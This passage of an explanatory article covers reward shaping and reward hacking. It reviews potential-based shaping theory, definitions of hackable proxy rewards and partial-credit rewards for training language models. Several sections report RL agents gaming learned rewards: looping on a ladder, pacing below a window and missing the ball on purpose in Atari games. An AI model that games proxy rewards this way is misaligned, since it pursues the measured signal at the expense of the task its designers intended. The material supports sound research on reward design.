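Many real tasks seem to fit this description, since a task usually ends when the system reaches the goal, while the system can often repeat or prolong the steps leading up to it. But the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

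Marklund and colleagues offer a thought experiment about how the problem might look in practice. Exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder asks patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and then for longer. Suppose an AI therapist earns proxy reward whenever a patient resists for a short period, and cured patients stop coming. The therapist could then earn the most reward by asking for short periods forever. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a well-intentioned company would fix the problem once it noticed, but they worry that the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own fix.

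### When people judge by progress

A designer can also create a progress reward by accident. Many systems learn their reward function from people, who watch two short clips of behavior and choose the better one. A standard method assumes that people compare only the rewards earned within each clip. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give the example of a robot that is supposed to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. If neither clip shows the robot reaching the treasure, the method assumes that the person has no preference. But a person would probably choose the clip in which the robot heads toward the treasure, and the method would then infer that getting closer is rewarding in itself.

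Marklund and colleagues prove that this can produce complete conflation. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state and judge each step by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. With unlimited data that links all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the best policy under that reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is greater than about 1.01. The terminal goal is worth reaching only if M is greater than 1, so the policy fails to reach it in nearly every case where it should.

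As evidence from trained agents, Marklund and colleagues cite *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the game score. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict rewards from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. Ibarz and colleagues normally kept updating the reward model while the agent trained, but in one experiment they froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose during training while their true score collapsed.

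Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that had to climb a ladder on the way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could keep collecting the learned reward there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. In Private Eye, the agent was supposed to jump up to a window and catch a suspect, but it moved left and right below the window, collecting reward from the model but no points in the game. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the model also rewarded near misses. Marklund and colleagues regard that as a separate problem from conflation.

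These agents behaved as the three-state example predicts, but human judgment probably wasn't the cause, because in most of the experiments, including those that produced these reward models, a program chose between clips according to the true game score. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the behavior to imprecise timing in the learned reward. The reward model learned from totals over whole clips, so it had trouble distinguishing the moment that earned the points from the moments just before it. Rewarding the agent slightly too early was enough to create a state where it gained more by staying than by moving on.

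Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When they kept updating it, the labeler could mark down the new behavior as soon as it became common. But this works only if the labeler dislikes the behavior. In some runs, human labelers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

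## Which progress rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer can try to prevent looping by making the goal reward large enough, but the necessary amount depends heavily on the discount factor. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of progress reward that needs no such calculation. The designer picks a function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

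to the task's own reward at every step. Their theorem is that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. The potential can be a careful estimate or complete nonsense. Nonsense can slow learning by any amount, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out, but the best policy stays the same.

### Why the extra reward cancels out

Suppose a system passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

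(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and with the same discount both times, so only the two ends survive. For an attempt of N steps, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result as

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

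The system's actions can't affect −Φ(s₀), because the starting state is set before it acts. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero if the attempt goes on forever and Φ is bounded, and it is zero if the attempt ends in a state with potential 0. In both cases, shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

This argument proves slightly more than the theorem, because it shows that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the best one. Klassen notes that a policy that is close to optimal with shaping is also close to optimal without it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the cancellation also works for a system that sees only part of its surroundings, because it happens within each attempt.

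### The robot and the door again

With the robot five steps from the door and γ = 0.99 as before, let Φ be minus the distance to the door, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the door. Stepping forward gives a progress reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back gives 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. The round trip still gives a total of about 0.1 after the second reward is discounted by one step.

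But now compare the totals:

| Behavior | Shaping total | Total with a goal reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Step forward and back forever | 5 | 5 |
| Stand still forever | 5 | 5 |
| Walk straight to the door | 5 | 14.6 |

The shaping total is the same in every row, so the best policy depends only on the goal reward. Walking to the door is best whenever the goal reward is above zero, whereas with the gains-only reward the goal reward had to be more than 48.7.

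The reward is harmless even though the robot gets a positive amount for going around a loop, because looping delays the shaping reward it has yet to collect. A robot five steps from the goal still has a shaping total of 5 to collect. A two-step loop reduces the discounted value of that total by 5 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.1. The robot gets exactly that much from the loop, so the two amounts cancel. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the general formula: when Φ is negative, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s adds (1 − γᴸ) × |Φ(s)| to the robot's reward. When Φ is positive, the loop subtracts that amount.

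### Can other forms be safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential-based form is necessary to guarantee that the best policy stays the same in all tasks. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change to the reward can make a suboptimal policy best in some tasks, though not in every task.

Suppose two equally long routes lead from A to B, and an extra reward adds 0.2 more to the first than to the second. In a task where the second route is better by 0.1 under the original reward, the extra reward would reverse the choice. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to both routes, so it can't reverse the choice between them in any task.

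A designer who knows the task can therefore use other forms without changing the best policy. For example, the gains-only reward works for the robot if γ is 0.99 and the reward at the door is 50. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But using that result requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, and designers often turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know that.

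*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a milestone reward can change which behavior is preferred, even though the system can collect it only once. Suppose the robot can reach the door in 5 steps for a reward of 1, or take a 25-step route that passes a milestone worth 0.25 on step 10. With γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.96 and the detour 1.01, so the robot should take the detour.

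We can turn the milestone into a potential by setting Φ to 0.25 once the robot has passed it and 0 before. The robot then gets almost 0.25 on reaching the milestone, loses 0.0025 on each later step, and loses 0.25 on entering the door, where the potential is 0. The discounted total of these rewards is zero, so the robot no longer gains by taking the detour. The state must record whether the robot has passed the milestone. Klassen explains that in one of the original test tasks, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the state kept track of which flags it had.

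### How the attempt ends

To guarantee that the best policy stays the same, the potential must be zero wherever an attempt ends. Grześ gives an example in which breaking this rule changes the best policy. An agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so they favor the final state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

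Dropping the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve this, because the same difference in potential could occur one step earlier. Grześ's solution is to keep the last payment but treat the final potential as 0. If Φ is the fraction of the distance covered and the robot is at 0.8, stepping through the door then earns −0.8 in shaping. That looks like a penalty for finishing, but staying at 0.8 costs 0.008 per step, which also adds up to 0.8. (Without discounting, staying costs nothing, so the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state.)

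The potential must also be set to zero when a time limit cuts an attempt short, though the same state can keep its usual potential when the robot passes through it in the middle of another attempt. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not zero the potential at their time limit of 324 steps. Because 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04, this could distort a return by at most 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 20 steps, the distortion could have been as much as 82%.

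### Using the same discount

The γ in the shaping reward has to match the γ in the return. Grześ notes that paying Φ(next) − Φ(current), the plain difference reward, loses the general guarantee when the return is discounted. Rearranging shows what it adds:

Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest is a small level reward.

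At γ = 0.99 this is only 1% of the potential per step, but it can matter in a long task. Suppose the robot can drive in 10 steps to a window next to the goal, where its measured progress is 0.9 but it can't get through. The real route takes 200 steps, and measured progress stays at 0 until the last one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Under the plain difference reward, the discounted return is 0.86 for parking at the window and 0.27 for taking the real route. Under potential-based shaping, the returns are 0 for the window and 0.14 for the real route, the same as without shaping.

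### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), Devlin and Kudenko showed that the guarantee still holds in this case. The sum still telescopes as long as the potential subtracted when the system leaves a state is the same as the one added when it arrived there.

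The potential must not vary with the action unless the learner corrects for it. The proof works because −Φ(s) is the same for every action available in state s. If the potential also depends on the action, subtracting it can change which action looks best. Suppose going left is truly worth 1 and going right 0.9, but the potential is 0.5 for left and 0 for right. The shaped values are then 0.5 and 0.9, so the learner goes right. To choose correctly, it has to add the potentials back before comparing the actions.

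Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make arbitrary advice safe. One example of such advice was the reward for moving right or down that sent their grid agent back and forth. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns a potential from the advice while the agent trains. This potential is the negative of the estimated future advice rewards after each action, and the method rewards the agent for changes in it. They argued that the best policy stays the same if the potential starts at zero.

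Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. Summing the shaping rewards from any step onward leaves the current potential of the chosen action, not the potential from the start of training. The current potential depends on the agent's past behavior and differs between actions. Once the potential has settled, the expected shaping reward for each step equals the original advice, so the method in effect adds an arbitrary reward.

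The test used a grid of four squares and advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. An agent using the published method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. It did settle on that route when it added the current potential back before choosing actions. But with good advice, this corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The potential of advised actions kept getting more negative, so adding it back penalized the actions the advice was supposed to encourage.

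Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of values from the real reward and another from the advice. It chooses actions using a weighted combination of the two, and the weight on the advice falls steadily to zero. The agent found the shortest route in the four-square grid despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in the larger grid and in the pole-balancing task.

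PIES preserves the best policy by eventually ignoring the advice, so its guarantee is of a different kind. The designer also has to decide how quickly the advice's weight should fall. In the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues removed bad advice over about 5 episodes and good advice over about 50, but a designer who already knew which advice was bad wouldn't use it.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the potential-based approach to bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history, such as rewards for finding something new. These bonuses can distract an agent indefinitely. For example, one agent rewarded for encountering things it couldn't predict kept watching a screen of random images. The paper's method converts the bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policies, provided the bonus doesn't depend on future actions.

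### A head start for the learner

If shaping can't change where learning should end up, it can only help on the way there. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for Q-learning. He compared two learners:

- One starts with all its value estimates at 0 and receives potential-based shaping.
- The other receives no shaping, but its estimates for each state start at Φ(state).

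Suppose both learners move from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 3, with γ = 0.9 and no task reward. The shaped learner receives a reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, which is 0.7 above its old estimate of 0. The other learner receives no reward but values the new state at 3. After discounting, that is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is 0.7 above its old estimate of 2, so both learners make the same correction.

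Wiewiora proved by induction that if both learners have the same experiences, their estimates still differ by Φ(state) after every update. This difference is the same for all actions in a state. Most of the common rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so with these rules both learners choose each action with the same probability.

Potential-based shaping therefore gives the learner a first guess, and the benefit depends on how good that guess is. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using an approximation of the best return available from each state. Klassen explains that if the guess were perfect, the best shaped return would be 0 everywhere. Optimal actions would have an expected shaped reward of 0 and all others would have less, so the learner would never have to look more than one step ahead.

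Wiewiora points out that a bad potential can make the search for the goal exponentially long, just as bad initial estimates can. For a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, he recommends setting the initial estimates directly instead of using shaping rewards.

His proof also covers related methods that update a table of values, but not neural networks trained with policy gradients, which have no such table. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that something similar happens for these networks. If the network that predicts the baseline has correctly learned to subtract Φ from its prediction, the shaping reward cancels out of the advantage and does not affect the update. The shaping reward matters only while those predictions are still wrong, or if other parts of training, such as rescaling the rewards, prevent exact cancellation.

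### Raising or lowering the potential

Adding the same number c to every potential doesn't change how the states rank, but it changes the shaping reward for each ordinary step by −(1 − γ)c. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this change can determine whether a learner benefits from the potential at all.

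Suppose γ is 0.95, a step toward the goal earns 0.02 and a step away earns −0.02. The learner has just tried an action for the first time, so it compares the shaped reward plus 0.95 times its initial estimate with the initial estimate itself:

| Initial estimate | Result of a step toward the goal | Result of a step away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97, so the estimate falls | 0.93, so the estimate falls |
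| 0 | 0.02, so the estimate rises | −0.02, so the estimate falls |
| −1 | −0.93, so the estimate rises | −0.97, so the estimate rises |

Only the learner that starts at 0 gets useful guidance. A learner that starts at 1 lowers its estimate of each action it tries, so it has to try all the others. A learner that starts at −1 raises its estimate of each action it tries, so it tends to repeat whichever action it tried first.

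Müller and Kudenko found this effect even when the potential exactly equaled the best return from each state. In a 25-by-25 grid, agents that started with estimates of 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly, and starting at 0.01 instead made their performance more stable.

They fix this by shifting the potential to match the initial estimates. If the estimates start at 1 and ordinary steps earn no task reward, the designer lowers all the potentials by 1. In a second grid experiment, they tried three initial values with several shifts, and only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

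The shift can't apply to end states, where the potential has to stay at 0, and this causes trouble when each step carries a penalty. For a task reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, the recommended shift is about −20, so ending the attempt anywhere earns a shaping reward of roughly 20. Some of Müller and Kudenko's agents learned to return to a place where an earlier attempt had run out of time, while others found the goal very quickly. Their neural-network agents didn't have this problem in Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. That task also gives −1 per step, and the shift that offset this penalty led most reliably to good policies.

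The size of the potential also affects learning. If the robot's potential is 5 next to the door and the goal reward is only 1, the robot earns 1 − 5 = −4 for the final step. Going in is still the best policy, but the first time the learner reaches the goal, it lowers its estimate of that step's value.

### Same best policy, different training

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential matters for PPO, the policy-gradient method from the planning experiments. Their agent had to cross a strip of lava through a single gap in a small grid, seeing only a 7-by-7 area. Touching the lava ended the attempt with no reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. A third reward used the straight-line distance but paid only for gains. Each row covers ten runs:

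| Reward added during training | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Attempts ending in lava, early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 23% |
| Potential: straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53% |
| Potential: shortest safe path | 93% | 0 | 29% |
| Gains-only: straight-line distance | 0% | 10 | 8% |

The second and fourth rows use the same measure of progress, and the main difference is whether the agent loses reward when it retreats. With the gains-only reward, the agents went in loops. They also failed in all ten runs of an easier task in which a wall replaced the lava.

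The first three rows have essentially the same best policy, but their training results are very different. The shortest-path potential leads the agent through the gap, while the straight-line potential often leads it toward the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant here, but it was clearer when the agent could see only a 5-by-5 area.

The extra deaths come from the rule that protects the best policy, which sets the potential of every end state to 0, including lava. The potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so halfway along, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so the goal reward makes reaching the goal the better choice. But an agent that has rarely reached the goal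 has mostly seen the 0.5 reward for stepping into lava.

Even the shortest-path potential sometimes hurt learning. In the easier task with the 5-by-5 view, three of ten agents trained with it got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten without shaping succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the small rewards for standing still, so they shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized. Two of ten agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

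### Teaching a humanoid to run

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed. The three measures of good form were an upright torso, a body height near 0.60 meters, and straight, symmetrical legs. One version rewarded the robot at every step for its current level on these measures, another rewarded it for changes in them, and a third had only the basic rewards for speed, smoothness and avoiding falls.

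Over ten runs each, all three versions reached similar performance. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the level reward and 2.025 for the basic rewards alone.

The larger benefit appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each extra reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The potential-based version changed little. With a large level reward, the robot improved its form at the expense of running, and the reward for an upright torso was especially harmful because running involves leaning and swaying. Even at the normal weights, the level reward kept the robot's body at an average height of 0.596 meters, almost exactly on target, whereas the potential-based version ran at 0.639 meters. For an engineer who doesn't know the right weights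 in advance, tolerance for different weights may matter more than a small gain in speed.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this experiment. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made training unstable, so they used γ = 1 in the shaping reward and 0.99 in the rest of the training, and acknowledged that they had "technically sacrificed" the guarantee. By the rearrangement above, their reward is potential-based shaping plus a level reward of 1% of the potential. The level reward is small enough that the experiment is still good evidence about the potential-based form, but their choice shows that practitioners may give up the exact guarantee to make training work.

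### How rare are safe proxies?

A potential-based reward is safe because it ranks all policies exactly as the task's own reward does. Perhaps a proxy could rank some unequal policies as equal without ever ranking a worse policy above a better one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this question. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Let J₁ be the expected return under the first reward and J₂ the expected return under the second. The pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

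J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and improving a policy under one reward can never make it worse under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

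But policies in reinforcement learning usually involve chance. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans anything else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5) but lower on the true reward (0.6 against 1.5), so the pair of rewards is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so small changes in the action probabilities can expose any disagreement between the rewards. Considering only policies that score well under the proxy doesn't avoid this problem. Useful exceptions exist when the set of policies is finite, and *Imperfect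 World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected statement of the conditions.

So potential-based shaping passes this test, but a progress reward that changes the ranking of policies fails it, unless it scores all policies equally. The test is very strict, since ranking one pair of policies in the wrong order is enough to fail, even if training would never move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues chose it because we can't assume that a learner will find the best policy, or predict what it will try along the way.

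*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead proposes a definition based on the result of optimization. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The two definitions can classify the same progress reward differently. With a payment of 50 at the door and γ = 0.99, the gains-only reward makes going through the door best, so optimizing it fully does no harm. But it also ranks looping forever above waiting 100 steps and then walking to the door, even though the loop never gets there. That makes it hackable by the stricter definition. A learner that hasn't yet found the direct route could switch from arriving late to looping while its training reward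 rises.

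## Does partial credit help a language model learn the whole task?

Suppose a language model writes a program that passes seven of ten tests. The designer can give the model a reward of 0.7, the fraction of tests passed, or 0 because the program didn't pass them all. The designer faces the same choice when an answer follows only one of two instructions. In both examples, the model gets a single reward for the finished answer, unlike a reward for each reasoning step or for the state of an agent's workspace.

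A fully correct answer earns 1 with or without partial credit, and any other answer earns less. So if the model can answer correctly, partial credit doesn't change which behavior is best, and the model can't earn extra reward by repeating partial steps in a loop. But partial credit can still change which behavior the model learns during training.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score 0, so partial credit can give it a signal when no attempt fully succeeds. Suppose the model writes eight programs, and one passes seven of the tests while the others pass only two each. After group normalization, rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives the best program an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. One correct program and seven failures would get the same advantages under the all-or-nothing reward, so the update reinforces the partly correct program as strongly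 as it would a correct one.

Some designers give credit for even less. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write secure code, gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes seven of ten gets 0.88.

### Why half-right answers can crowd out right ones

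Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze how partial credit can slow learning down. In their simplified setting, the model answers a single prompt and has a score for each possible answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the score. If the answers have nothing in common, policy-gradient training changes each answer's score at a rate of

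probability × advantage

with the current average reward as the baseline. Probability matters because the model has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it. An answer that comes up 30 times as often gets 30 times as many chances.

For example, let the half-right answer have a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 0.8, and let the right answer have a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1. Everything else gets −1. The average reward is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.69 = −0.44, which gives:

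| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half right | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.372 |
| Right | 0.01 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.0144 |
| Wrong (all together) | 0.69 | −1 | −0.56 | −0.386 |

The right answer has the larger advantage, but the half-right answer's push is about 26 times stronger. The right answer's probability can even fall at first while its score rises, because the half-right answer's score rises much faster and the probabilities have to add up to 1. In this example, that happens whenever three or more wrong answers share the 0.69 equally.

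Eventually the model gives the half-right answer almost every time, and the training signal fades. When that answer has a probability of 0.999 and the right and wrong answers have 0.0005 each, the average reward is almost 0.8. The push toward the right answer is then about 0.0001, more than a hundred times weaker than at the start. With GRPO, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts would contain only the half-right answer and so provide no training signal.

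If the half-right answer also gets −1, the average reward drops to −0.98, and training reinforces only the right answer.

### How long can the delay last?

The main theorem of Shang and colleagues compares these two ways of scoring the half-right answer. Let π be the right answer's probability at the start. To bring the average reward close to the maximum, training needs

- at least on the order of π^(−14/13) units of time if the half-right answer gets its in-between reward
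- at most on the order of π^(−1) if it gets the same low reward as the wrong answers

The first bound grows faster as π shrinks, so the delay can exceed any given length of time if the right answer is rare enough. But the ratio between the two proven bounds grows slowly, doubling only when the right answer becomes 2^13 = 8,192 times rarer.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- There is one prompt with a finite set of answers: one right, one half right, and the rest equally bad.
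- Raising one answer's score has no direct effect on the scores of the others.
- Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps, with no sampling noise.
- The right answer starts out very rare, and the half-right answer starts out with most of the probability.

The last assumption is more extreme than the example above. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the conditions require the wrong answers to have a total probability between 4% and 8%, and the right answer to have a probability below about one in a million. But Shang and colleagues also simulated milder cases, in which the half-right answer started at 50% and the right one at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy still concentrated on the half-right answer first, and the delay was longer when the right answer started out less likely. The same happened when they trained on sampled answers instead of the exact gradient.

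The title of their paper refers to a reward that scores a mediocre answer lower than it deserves. This error can speed up learning. In a task where only full success counts, partial credit is the error. A corollary gives the same bounds for that case, so partial credit can slow learning even though the half-right answer never earns the highest reward.

### When the two answers are similar

In a real language model, training on one answer also changes the probability of others. To include this, Shang and colleagues describe each answer by a list of numbers and measure the similarity of two answers by the inner product of their lists. The change in an answer's score is then the sum, over all answers z, of

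probability of z × advantage of z × similarity of z to the answer

If a program uses the right algorithm but mishandles empty inputs, reinforcing it probably also makes the correct program more likely, since the two are nearly the same. A program that passes most tests by guessing a common output is much less similar to the correct one.

If the similarity between the half-right answer and the right one is positive and within a certain range, partial credit no longer causes the longer delay, and the time needed is at most on the order of π^(−1). If the two answers are similar enough, giving the half-right one a low reward becomes the mistake, because making it less likely also makes the right answer less likely, and the model never learns to give the right answer consistently.

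When similarity is negative, partial credit causes a longer delay, because every push toward the half-right answer directly lowers the right answer's score. From some starting points, the average reward never exceeds the half-right answer's reward, even though the model has settings that would produce the right answer almost every time.

### One instruction or both

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. To each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, they added two instructions from IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. Every prompt in a dataset had the same two constraints. They trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 answers per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

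When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it initially satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, two models from other developers, showed the same pattern.

In the Qwen experiments where joint success was rare, though, the all-or-nothing reward taught the model both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. The result depended on whether the model happened to produce enough fully correct answers early on. It could differ even between runs with the same random seed, because calculations on graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable.

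With some other pairs of constraints, however, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even though it was much more likely to satisfy one than the other at the start. With the all-or-nothing reward, it sometimes learned both at a similar pace and sometimes learned nothing, often because it almost never satisfied both at the start. So unequal starting rates suggest that partial credit may fail, but don't guarantee it. Shang and colleagues selected pairs that showed representative behaviors, so we can't infer from their results how common each outcome is.

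### Does the fraction of tests make a better coding reward?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for programming in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others, changing only the reward. Each run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem. They used GRPO and, for one model, also RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

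The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. A solution counts only if it passes every test.

| Model and method | All-tests reward, 1 attempt | Fraction reward, 1 attempt | All-tests reward, 16 attempts | Fraction reward, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
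| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With a single attempt, the two rewards give nearly the same results except on Qwen3-4B. With 16 attempts, the fraction reward does slightly worse in every row. Those gaps are only seven to nine problems each, so they are weak evidence that partial credit hurts, but there is no sign that it improves final performance.

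Partial credit sped up early training of the DeepSeek model with GRPO. The speedup was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which magnifies small differences between failed programs. In the earlier example of eight programs, RLOO would give the seven-test program an advantage of 0.5, half what a correct program among complete failures would get.

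Two modified rewards didn't help either. Giving more weight to harder tests led to 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. Using the fraction reward for the first 256 updates and the all-tests reward after that led to 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly identical to using the all-tests reward throughout.

### When passing more tests means being further from a solution

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass either all the tests or none, which would make the two rewards almost identical. Among the groups in which rewards differed, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the attempts had a score strictly between 0 and 1.

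So they looked at the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 attempts was fully correct, and had a stronger model write a correct solution to each. Then they made one small GRPO update with the fraction reward and checked whether the correct solution had become more likely. On average, its probability barely changed. Within a group, some attempts pushed the model toward the correct solution and others pushed it away, and these effects largely canceled out.

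The stronger model then compared the failed attempts with its own correct solution and sorted them into programs that a small fix might repair and programs that took a wrong approach, such as one that was far too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had attempts of both kinds. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best wrong-approach program passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), the update encouraged at least one wrong-approach program while discouraging at least one fixable one.

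In one problem, the program had to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each one. It passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it run out of time. Another attempt was closer to the correct method but passed fewer tests because of a logical error, so it received a lower fraction reward than the slow program.

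This makes the similarity condition concrete. Partial credit helps if the programs that earn it resemble correct ones, but the number of tests passed often doesn't measure that resemblance. The evidence is limited because many problems have several correct solutions, and an update could make a different correct solution more likely without affecting the reference solution. The test also covers only one update early in training, not the combined effect of hundreds.

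### Starting from zero

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a text language for the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions in it before. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept tapes containing a certain sequence of colors. At first, the model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

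They compared three ways of training it with GRPO:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| All tests | No progress |
| Fraction of tests | Early gains that level off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of attempts fully correct |
| Fraction of tests first, then all tests | Nearly 100% of puzzles solved |

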